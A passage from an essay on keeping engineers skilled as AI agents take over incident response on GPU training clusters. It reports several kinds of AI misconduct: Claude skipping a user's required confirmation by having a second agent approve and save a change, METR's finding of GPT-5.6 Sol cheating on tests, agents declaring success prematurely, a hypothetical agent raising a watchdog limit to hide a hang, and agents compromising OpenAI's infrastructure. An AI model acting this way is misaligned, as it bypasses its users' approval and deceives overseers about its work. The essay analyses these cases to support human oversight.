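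Real engineers are less independent than this, since they read the same runbooks and learned from the same colleagues. They also change their minds after a failed fix, and an agent may too if its record of the failure carries over to the next shift. Still, an agent that habitually makes a mistake, like Claude's about the lost cache, repeats it no matter who is on call.

Reed cites an experiment with nurses that suggests how harmful shared errors can be. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, the nurses performed 53 to 67 percent better than they did without it. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96 to 120 percent worse. If every prediction were at one extreme or the other, the midpoints of these ranges imply that the AI would have to be accurate more than about 64 percent of the time to help on average. Nurses judge patients under different conditions from engineers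 reading logs, and this account of the experiment comes from a talk, so only the asymmetry between the gains and the larger losses is worth applying to a lab.

An approval step can interrupt a shared mistake only if someone independent gives the approval. In another of Reed's cases, a user asked Claude to add a translated phrase to a program and to confirm with them before making the change. Claude handed the work to a second agent, then told it that the result looked perfect and that it could save the change. The user never got to confirm, and an incident followed.

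Errors can also persist in incident reports. Hochstein considers AI-written reports more dangerous than AI-written code or AI diagnosis, because code has tests and a wrong diagnosis leaves the system broken, but a wrong report can look plausible and go unnoticed. Reed says a summary covers what was visible. He recalls an incident that happened because somebody came back from holiday, a detail he doubts an AI would have asked about. If agents consult old reports when they investigate, as Anthropic's agent for build failures consults its file of lessons, one mistaken explanation can mislead the next several investigations.

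### Faults that automation hides

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. Reed's example is an autopilot that holds a plane straight despite a damaged rudder. It applies more and more correction until it reaches its limit, then switches itself off. The plane then turns violently, surprising a crew who thought everything was normal.

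Restart software can hide a fault in a training run. Si and colleagues describe a job on 8,000 GPUs at Meta that kept restarting while the error logs failed to show why. Training resumed after each restart, so a dashboard that showed only the job's current state would have looked healthy most of the time. The cause was one faulty network card, and Meta's analysis software eventually identified the machine it was in.

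Other faults slow the job without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, describes grey failures, in which built-in recovery mechanisms keep a part working at reduced speed. It cites measurements showing that grey failures caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and notes that hardware faults can last much longer. If one slow machine makes a run 10 percent slower for a week without triggering an alert, the laboratory loses about 17 hours, which is most of the time lost to a hard incident in the invented example.

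Automation can also uncover such faults, and Bainbridge proposed that it watch for unusual movements in the variables it controls. Meta's tool in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* finds slow ranks by adding up how long each one spends in collectives. The rank with the lowest total is usually the slow one, because it arrives last and never has to wait. In *Guard* (2026), on managing unhealthy machines, a person marked a machine for replacement, without testing it again, if it had needed triage three times in a week. In the team's experience, such machines were beyond repair.

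The history of repairs matters more here than anyone's diagnostic skill. A shortage of spare machines, for example, is easy to overlook. If a run has 20 spares and loses one machine a day, and nobody repairs the broken ones, it looks healthy for 20 days. On the 21st, the software has no machine to swap in, and an engineer gets the first alert, three weeks after the spares began running out.

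## Keeping engineers in practice, and the case against it

Bainbridge proposed keeping operators in practice with a short period of hands-on control in each shift and time on a simulator. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of how much human skill a firm should keep while its AI improves, lists other methods that institutions already use, including settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before a person gets access to the tool, and a rule that people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI.

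Proposed remedies are much more common than tests of them. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, for example, covers a discussion among incident specialists and recommends rehearsed outages and regular drills, but offers no evidence that either works. A laboratory will have to adopt each remedy without knowing how much it helps, so the time and money it takes matter a good deal.

### Leaving some incidents to people

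The simplest remedy is for engineers to handle a fixed share of incidents without the agent. The hypothetical laboratory in the cost example has 30 routine incidents a month, each of which takes an engineer 1 hour or an agent 0.2 hours. If engineers handle three of them by hand, the laboratory spends an extra 2.4 hours. Its one hard incident takes 24*k* hours, so the practice saves time overall if it lowers *k* by more than 0.1, for example from 1.5 to below 1.4.

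Three incidents a month is not much practice for a rota of 12, though. Each engineer would get one every four months.

| Routine incidents kept by hand each month | Gap for each of 12 engineers | Extra hours a month | Fall in *k* needed, one hard incident a month | Fall in *k* needed, one hard incident a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 months | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
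| 12 | 1 month | 9.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The last column shows how the case changes when hard incidents are rare. With one a year, even the smallest amount of practice would have to shorten that outage by 29 hours before it saved anything on average. A laboratory might still want the practice as insurance against an outage of several days before a release.

It also matters which incidents engineers handle themselves. Most routine failures are crashes in which the software already identifies the faulty machine, so an engineer learns very little from swapping it. Hangs and slowdowns are better practice because the symptom doesn't show the cause.

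A laboratory can give its engineers most of the practice without leaving the cluster idle. The software would save each rank's flight-recorder log, call stack and power readings, then restart the job. An engineer would diagnose the failure from the saved files while training continued. If saving the files takes five minutes, three incidents take up fifteen minutes of cluster time, and the practice is worthwhile if *k* falls by just over 0.01. ByteDance's engineers already do something similar when they stress-test isolated machines after the job has moved to standby ones. However, the engineer can't test a guess on the stopped job, and doesn't get experience of doing so while people wait.

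The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing whether it helps to reserve a share of work for people to do unaided, and they are not very reassuring. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If the software caused that fall, keeping nearly half the work unaided did not prevent it. The Japanese centre had the software in half of its rooms and saw no decline. A reserved share may protect knowledge better than habits of attention, but these studies can't show that. A 10 percent share on a cluster is also far smaller than the unaided share in either study.

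### Simulators and planted faults

Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions needed an expensive one. Cluster engineers rarely use such reactions. She thought simple pictures were enough to teach people to recognise some faults that show on the control panel once its readings have settled. People need a running simulator to learn to recognise a fault from changes over time.

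Once every rank has stopped in a hang, the logs and power readings stay the same. A folder of files from an old hang, with the answer removed, therefore makes a reasonable exercise and uses no accelerators. Intermittent slowdowns and silent corruption unfold over time, so they need recorded measurements that the trainee can step through, or a live job with a fault in it.

Software companies also deliberately disable parts of their systems to find out whether the rest keeps working, a practice called chaos engineering. A game day is a scheduled session in which a team responds to such a failure. Google's disaster exercises do this for large outages. These rehearsals test things that reviewing old logs cannot, such as whether the on-call engineer can still log in when the usual login service is down.

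Stalling a run on 16,384 GPUs for an hour costs about $48,000, while sixteen H100s cost about $47 an hour at the same rental price, so it makes sense to plant practice faults in a small job. The Samsung hang would be easy to reproduce. An instructor could give sixteen ranks a few dozen blocks of text each, with one rank getting fewer than the others. That rank would leave the loop first, and within minutes the trainee would have a stalled job, a utilization gauge at 100 percent and no error in the system log. Meta's engineers injected about 1,500 failures into test jobs to check the software that finds stalled ranks. Those failures could also train engineers, who have little chance to find such ranks themselves now that the software does it in seconds.

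Small jobs won't reproduce a fault that needs dozens or thousands of servers, like the storage queue fault at Lablup. Bainbridge went further, writing that "unknown faults cannot be simulated" and that even where engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave if it happened. She concluded that training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, and that practice in recognising faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

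Simulation still helps with unfamiliar faults, because the trainer can set a known fault that the trainee has never seen. The trainee then practises reasoning from the evidence to a cause that no runbook has suggested. On a cluster, useful habits to practise include looking for the earliest point at which the ranks diverged, regardless of which error arrived first, and asking whether the most visible change is an effect of the fault. Exercises need a tempting false clue, such as the one that misled Tencent's operators, a network port that went down on the same machine as a slow GPU.

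In an exercise, trainees could also look for the flaw in an agent's confident but wrong explanation. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate of automation in live operation, because operators would stop trusting the automation. False explanations should therefore appear only in exercises that everyone knows are exercises.

The best evidence for simulation comes from medical training. Gan and Gan cite McGaghie and colleagues (2011), who found that simulation with deliberate practice did better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Gan and Gan add that an organisation has to check, task by task, whether designed exercises cover the range of cases met in routine work. No laboratory can check this in advance for novel incidents, but it can test whether engineers solve unfamiliar planted faults faster after six months of exercises than before.

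### A guess before the agent's answer

A less demanding remedy is to change the order in which an engineer reads the incident page. The page first shows the symptoms, the times and the changes the agent made. The engineer writes one sentence on the likely cause and one on what would disprove it, and the page then shows the agent's explanation. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function. *Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper on learning while working with coding agents, describes such steps as a way to make people engage deliberately before they accept an AI's output.

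The step probably has to be part of the software, because a line in the runbook asking engineers to stay sceptical would probably do little. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that even experts follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice and miss problems it doesn't flag, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented this.

If engineers at the hypothetical laboratory spend ten minutes thinking independently about the one hard incident each month, a fall of 0.007 in *k* makes up for the time. Doing the same for all 30 routine incidents would add five hours to the six they now take. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Independent thought suits the incidents that an agent escalates,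 and perhaps a small sample of the others.

Asking engineers to guess the cause before they see the agent's answer also leaves a record. Once somebody confirms the cause, the team can mark each guess right or wrong, and after a year it knows how often its engineers were right without the agent's help. An engineer in a hurry can type "network" and click through, though making the guesses visible to colleagues might discourage this.

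*Agents That Teach* proposes a less intrusive approach, in which a second agent, separate from the one doing the work, would explain things in a side channel. It would do this only when an interruption seems worthwhile, and at a level that fits what the developer already knows. Engineers would accept this more readily because it never holds them up. But in the learning experiments, people who did some of the thinking themselves performed better, and an explanation that arrives after the job is running again is easy to skip.

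### Rules for recent practice

Rules set a minimum amount of practice for pilots and reactor operators. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every licence holder also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

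If a rota of 12 engineers copied the pilots' rule, it would need 36 unaided incidents a quarter, or 12 a month. The last row of the table shows this case, which takes 9.6 hours of cluster time and is expensive unless engineers diagnose from saved files. Copying the reactor rule literally would be a mistake, because an engineer could sit through seven quiet shifts a quarter and diagnose nothing. A laboratory should count diagnoses instead of shifts.

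Gan and Gan suggest the same three elements for people who check AI's work, which are a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The size of the minimum would depend on how well people need to perform without the tool. Someone also has to track how much unaided work people do. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to build manual flying into normal operations, but three years later its auditor found that it was poorly placed to tell how often pilots flew by hand. A laboratory should find this easier to track, because its incident software can record who diagnosed each incident.

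Measuring an engineer's skill precisely takes many test cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures how well people tell the two apart with a standard error of about 0.25, on a score of around 1.6 in their example. Ten planted faults a year would give a far less precise score for each engineer. Such a test would reveal somebody who had forgotten nearly everything, but random error would hide a gradual decline unless the laboratory pooled results across the team.

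### Google's argument for letting manual skill go

In Google's paper on AI in reliability engineering, Papapanagiotou and colleagues reject much of this. They write that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They argue that engineers should instead define the limits within which agents act, curate verified examples for testing agents, and govern what the agents do.

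Their main reason is volume. Google's teams aim to make up to four times as many code changes, and the company wants to keep operations costs steady. *Managing the Human Fallback* reports that AI generates, and engineers approve, about three-quarters of new Google code, up from half in late 2025. If incidents grow with code, having a person respond to each one will soon take far more people than Google wants to hire.

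*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on network operations, reports benefits of the kind Google expects. Agents resolved well-understood incidents about a hundred times faster than people did. Fewer incidents needed human attention, so engineers could concentrate on new kinds of failure and on improving the system. Written playbooks also preserved knowledge that only senior engineers had held, and the quality of the response no longer depended on how tired an engineer was. Much of this should hold for clusters, because nobody can restart a job by hand 80 times a day and there is no value in having a sleepy engineer respond at 4:30 a.m. for its own sake.

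Gan and Gan's model, written to show how organisations lose the ability to check work, supports Google's position better than these reports do. In the model, an organisation decides how much practice to provide, and human skill helps catch errors even while the automated checker works. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so the organisation provides less practice. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest, it detects 99.3 percent while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped practising altogether.

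Over a long history, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent, so letting the skill go was sensible on average. The harm comes in periods without a checker, when the first organisation misses 41.3 percent of errors and the second misses 23.0 percent. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors at any time would add about 15 percent to the first organisation's costs. These figures come from a simulation with chosen parameters. A laboratory can give more weight to the average than an airline can if its stalled runs can wait safely.

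The same model shows why a laboratory can't put off the decision until the agent fails, since retraining begun then would come too late to help with the current hang. If a tenth of the team's capability fades each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the team has to start with 37 percent more capability than the minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect.

### What engineers learn by testing agents

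Google's proposal would answer Bainbridge's objection if the new work kept engineers able to diagnose failures. Setting limits for agents does use diagnostic knowledge. For example, an engineer has to understand how silent corruption spreads to write a rule about which checkpoints an agent may restart from. But the engineer learned that from an incident, and writing the rule doesn't test whether the knowledge is still right, so the engineer gets feedback only when the rule fails.

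Curating examples gives engineers even less practice when it is done the quickest way. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, Google's software suggests exactly what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. The label records an action, such as rolling back a particular version of a program. An engineer could supply hundreds of these labels without diagnosing anything. Bainbridge noticed the same weakness in the older method of making operators keep a log so that they would stay attentive. People, she wrote, "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

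Google also samples incidents for experts to review by hand, which could give them practice at diagnosis. If the expert works out the cause from the raw evidence before seeing the agent's answer, the laboratory pays once for both an independent label and an hour of unaided diagnosis, and no accelerators sit idle. If the expert reads the agent's account first, the agent's mistakes carry over into the label, and the expert mostly practises agreeing with the agent.

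Reviewers might even learn faster than people on call. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) explains that an engineer who has seen a class of fault before recognises the symptoms and goes straight to the likely cause, whereas a newcomer investigates from first principles. A reviewer who works through 50 hangs a year would see many more than an engineer on a 12-person rota. This is a strong point in Google's favour, but recognition is of little use in a novel incident.

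Google's agents also depend on the skill that the company doesn't want to preserve artificially. AI Operator is guided by experts' past investigations and tested against experts' verified answers. As agents handle more incidents, new examples of people investigating unaided will come only from escalations and manual reviews. If the reviewers get worse, the verified answers will too, and a good score will be weaker evidence of the agent's ability.

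AI Operator still hands the problems it can't solve to people. Even at the second-highest of Google's autonomy levels, people handle new situations that need several steps. If engineers halt every agent during a catastrophic outage, people also have to take over the agents' routine work when they are busiest.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write of engineers moving away from being direct incident responders, and responders diagnose problems as well as run commands. The conflict with Bainbridge would mostly disappear if "manual intervention" meant only running the commands that move traffic or restart servers, since losing that work would hardly matter and would not bear on her worry about diagnosis.

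The argument is more convincing at Google's scale than at a laboratory's. If an agent at Google handled 5,000 incidents a year and escalated 5 percent of them, the resulting 250 hard cases, nearly five a week, would keep a small team of specialists in excellent practice without artificial measures. A training run that needs significant intervention once every 18 days gives a team almost nothing to specialise in.

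### How long partial automation will last

The problem might also be temporary. If agents will soon solve the hard incidents too, time spent keeping people in practice is wasted. That depends on how quickly agents improve compared with how quickly unused skills fade.

The most relevant numbers come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which measured how often agents succeeded at tasks the company's own researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Based on colleagues' impressions, the company also reports that agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Attendance fell at sessions where teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This reflects well on the agents, but it also removes a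 place where newer staff could watch others debug.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November estimated that, between March and October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 43 percent success rate for building research infrastructure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

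If the rate on the longer tasks kept rising by about three points a month, it would reach 90 percent in the spring of 2028, around the time OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Progress could be quicker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that judgement. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and the measure of progress covered tasks that are easy to check.

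The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts like these greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks give lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI estimate includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. A 24-hour incident is 90 times as long as a 16-minute task, or between six and seven doublings. If task length doubled every four months, agents would reach 24-hour incidents in a little over two years, still failing one time in five, and if it doubled every eight months, they would take more than four years.

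Agents get middling results in tests on incidents. In May, *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of realistic failures in online services, called the displacement of entry-level operations staff "currently distant" because even the best agents struggled. By October, GPT-6 Astra solved 65 percent of the 20 tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026), the best result of any agent it tested. Common failures were repairs that didn't last and agents declaring success too early. Both are worrying for a team that relies on engineers to take over, because the incident looks closed and nobody gets an alert.

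An agent can also find a shortcut. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counted an agent as cheating if the agent exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods. Its estimate of how long a task the model could do depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. An agent running a training cluster could take a similar shortcut by raising the watchdog's limit from 10 minutes to 30, which delays the alert without fixing the hang. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, titled their November assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

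Agents might take over most hard incidents in 18 months, or in more than four years. Estimates of skill loss vary just as widely, from losing half the gains of training in about six months to very little change in well-practised people. In the invented laboratory, suppose that *k* would rise by 0.02 a month without practice, reaching 1.24 after a year, and that handling three incidents a month by hand would prevent the whole rise. In the first month, the practice takes 2.4 hours and saves half an hour. In the fifth, it saves as much time as it takes, and after nine months the total time saved equals the total time spent. If *k* would rise by only 0.005 a month, reaching that point takes 39 months.

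An 18-month transition is therefore long enough to justify the practice if skill fades at the faster rate, but much too short at the slower one. The gains also shrink as agents improve. If agents solved half of the hard incidents from the start, the time to break even at the faster rate would rise from nine months to 19. Diagnosing from saved files avoids most of this uncertainty. It takes a quarter of an hour of cluster time a month, and if it prevented the same loss of skill, it would break even by the fourth month even at the slower rate. Even a laboratory that expects a short transition has little reason to skip it, though it has good reason to skip the remedies that take more cluster time.

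The share of work left to people could shrink for years without reaching zero, because new hardware and larger clusters keep producing failures that nobody has seen. *Managing the Human Fallback* also separates an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it functions, from its reliability, meaning how often it functions as intended. Better models improve capability but do little for reliability when the cause of failure is, for example, a login service that is down.

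A laboratory may even have to withdraw a capable agent. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. On 7 August, it confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and teams moved most of the freed capacity to other models. An on-call team that had come to depend on Astra would have had to switch to a weaker agent or rely on its own engineers, whether or not they were in practice.
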